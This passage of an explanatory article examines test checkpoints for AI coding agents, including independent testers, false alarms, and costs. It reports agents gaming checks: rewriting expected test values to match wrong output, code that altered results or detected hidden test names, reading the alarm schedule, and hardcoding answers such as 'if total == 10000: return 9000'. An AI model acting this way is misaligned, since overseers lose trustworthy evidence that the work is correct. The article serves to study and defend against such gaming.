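In one run, Kimi K3 misread a material parameter and used the misreading both in its program and in the results that its tests expected. The tests passed, but the program failed four of the five benchmark checks. Stricter assertions wouldn't have helped, because the program's output matched the expected results. Errors shared by a program and its tests were more than six times as common as permissive assertions, so an independent source for the expected results would probably catch more errors than tighter tolerances. Poor coverage was more common still, and an independent author can also leave cases untested, such as an order of exactly €100.

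Agents writing ordinary software have a similar problem. In the main runs of *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, agents ran tests before 97% of their submissions. Of the submissions that followed a passing test run, 8.3% failed the request's hidden tests, compared with 8.6% of all submissions. A stop hook that only makes agents run their own tests would mostly enforce what agents already do.

Hamdi and colleagues then tried a separate tester. It wrote tests from the task description, could run the coding agent's program but not read its source, and decided when to submit. It kept its tests and reran them on every new version. In one run, the first version matched a known solution almost perfectly, but the tester found errors under other loads. After two corrections, the program passed all 27 of the tester's tests and the independent evaluation. With GPT-6 Astra as the coder and Claude Fable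 5.1 as the tester, 92.9% of runs (79 of 85) ended with correct code. Without a tester, Astra succeeded in 82.4% of runs, but it wrote its program in a single response and couldn't run it. The higher success rate with the tester may therefore come partly from running the code at all.

Using a second model doesn't guarantee good tests. In the Amazon study, four models wrote test suites from the request alone. The developers' correct code passed only 30% to 56% of the suites that ran, so a checkpoint based on them would often have rejected correct work. For the shop, the user can supply the most important part of the test, a few orders and their totals, as in step 1 above, and the agent can write the rest.

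### Outdated tests and false alarms

A wrong test is more harmful at a checkpoint than elsewhere, because the agent can't finish until it has satisfied the test or used up its repairs. In the Amazon study, an agent followed wrong tests even without a checkpoint. An early request had removed a colon from a program's output, but two of the project's visible tests still expected it. Two requests later, Claude Fable 5 saw those tests fail and confirmed that they had also failed before its latest change. It then put the colon back "so all tests pass", and the program no longer met two earlier requests.

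A test can also fail at random, for example because it depends on a slow network. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* simulates this by telling agents that correct work has failed. In continuous conversations, about 98% of the unnecessary repairs left the code working. When one in ten correct submissions got a false alarm, completion fell by at most 2 points. When half of them did, the checkpoint lost most of its benefit. These alarms didn't name a test. A false alarm that demands a specific wrong result could do more damage, since the agent can comply only by breaking correct code.

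### Agents that change or outwit the check

The checkpoint's tests need to be protected from edits by the agent. In one of the 30 finite element runs labeled as fitting the test to the code, Kimi K3 replaced a correct expected value with a calculation that matched its wrong output. The agent could do the same with the stop hook above, because the folder `checks/` is part of the project.

The Amazon researchers encountered a more elaborate version of this problem while building their benchmark. They had GPT-5.6 Sol repair software environments that had failed an automatic check. An audit of the repaired environments found code that changed test results and code that behaved differently when it detected a hidden test's name. The check had been running inside the environment it was testing, so the researchers moved it to a separate environment. They also dropped 32 environments.

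Their final version starts from a clean copy of the environment and restores the test files before every run. It counts a skipped, deleted or renamed test as a failure, whereas an ordinary pytest run can succeed even if the agent has marked a failing test to be skipped. The hook's own files also need protection. In the first run of the false-alarm experiment, the researchers accidentally left the schedule of alarms where agents could read it, and GPT-5.6 Sol opened at least one of those files in 13% to 19% of attempts.

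An agent can also pass the tests without changing them by writing code that returns the expected answers only for their specific inputs. For example, `if total == 10000: return 9000` passes the test for a €100 order without implementing the discount. The researchers acknowledge that no benchmark based on tests can fully prevent this. They searched 26,355 recorded trajectories and found no confirmed case of an agent defeating the grader, but those agents couldn't see the hidden tests. Revealing a checkpoint's tests makes both repairs and special-casing easier. The shop's checkpoint could reduce the risk by also trying random amounts above €100 and checking that each total is 10% lower.

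One of the harnesses that Hamdi and colleagues used accepted a submission if the program had ended without an error the last time the agent ran it, but didn't check that the submitted code was the code that had run. Of the 15 runs in which the agent changed its code after the last test, 14 used this harness. A stop hook avoids the problem if it tests the files on disk when the agent tries to finish.

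### What a checkpoint costs

Running the tests took little time or money in the Amazon study. The median check took 16 to 17 seconds, and the researchers estimate that each check cost about a tenth of a cent in computing. Twenty checks would cost about 2 cents, while the agent's work on a series of 20 requests cost $9 to $22 on average, depending on the model. But these projects were small, with a median of 424 lines of code at the start. A large project's full test suite can take far longer, so its owner might run only the relevant tests after each request and the rest less often.

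Repairs use more resources than the checks. When agents worked in fresh conversations, repairs raised the median number of model calls per series by 8% to 35%. False alarms add unnecessary repairs, which took up about a third of all model calls when agents in continuous conversations received a false alarm for every second correct submission. The estimates leave out the work of writing and updating the tests, which may be the largest burden for the shop's user.
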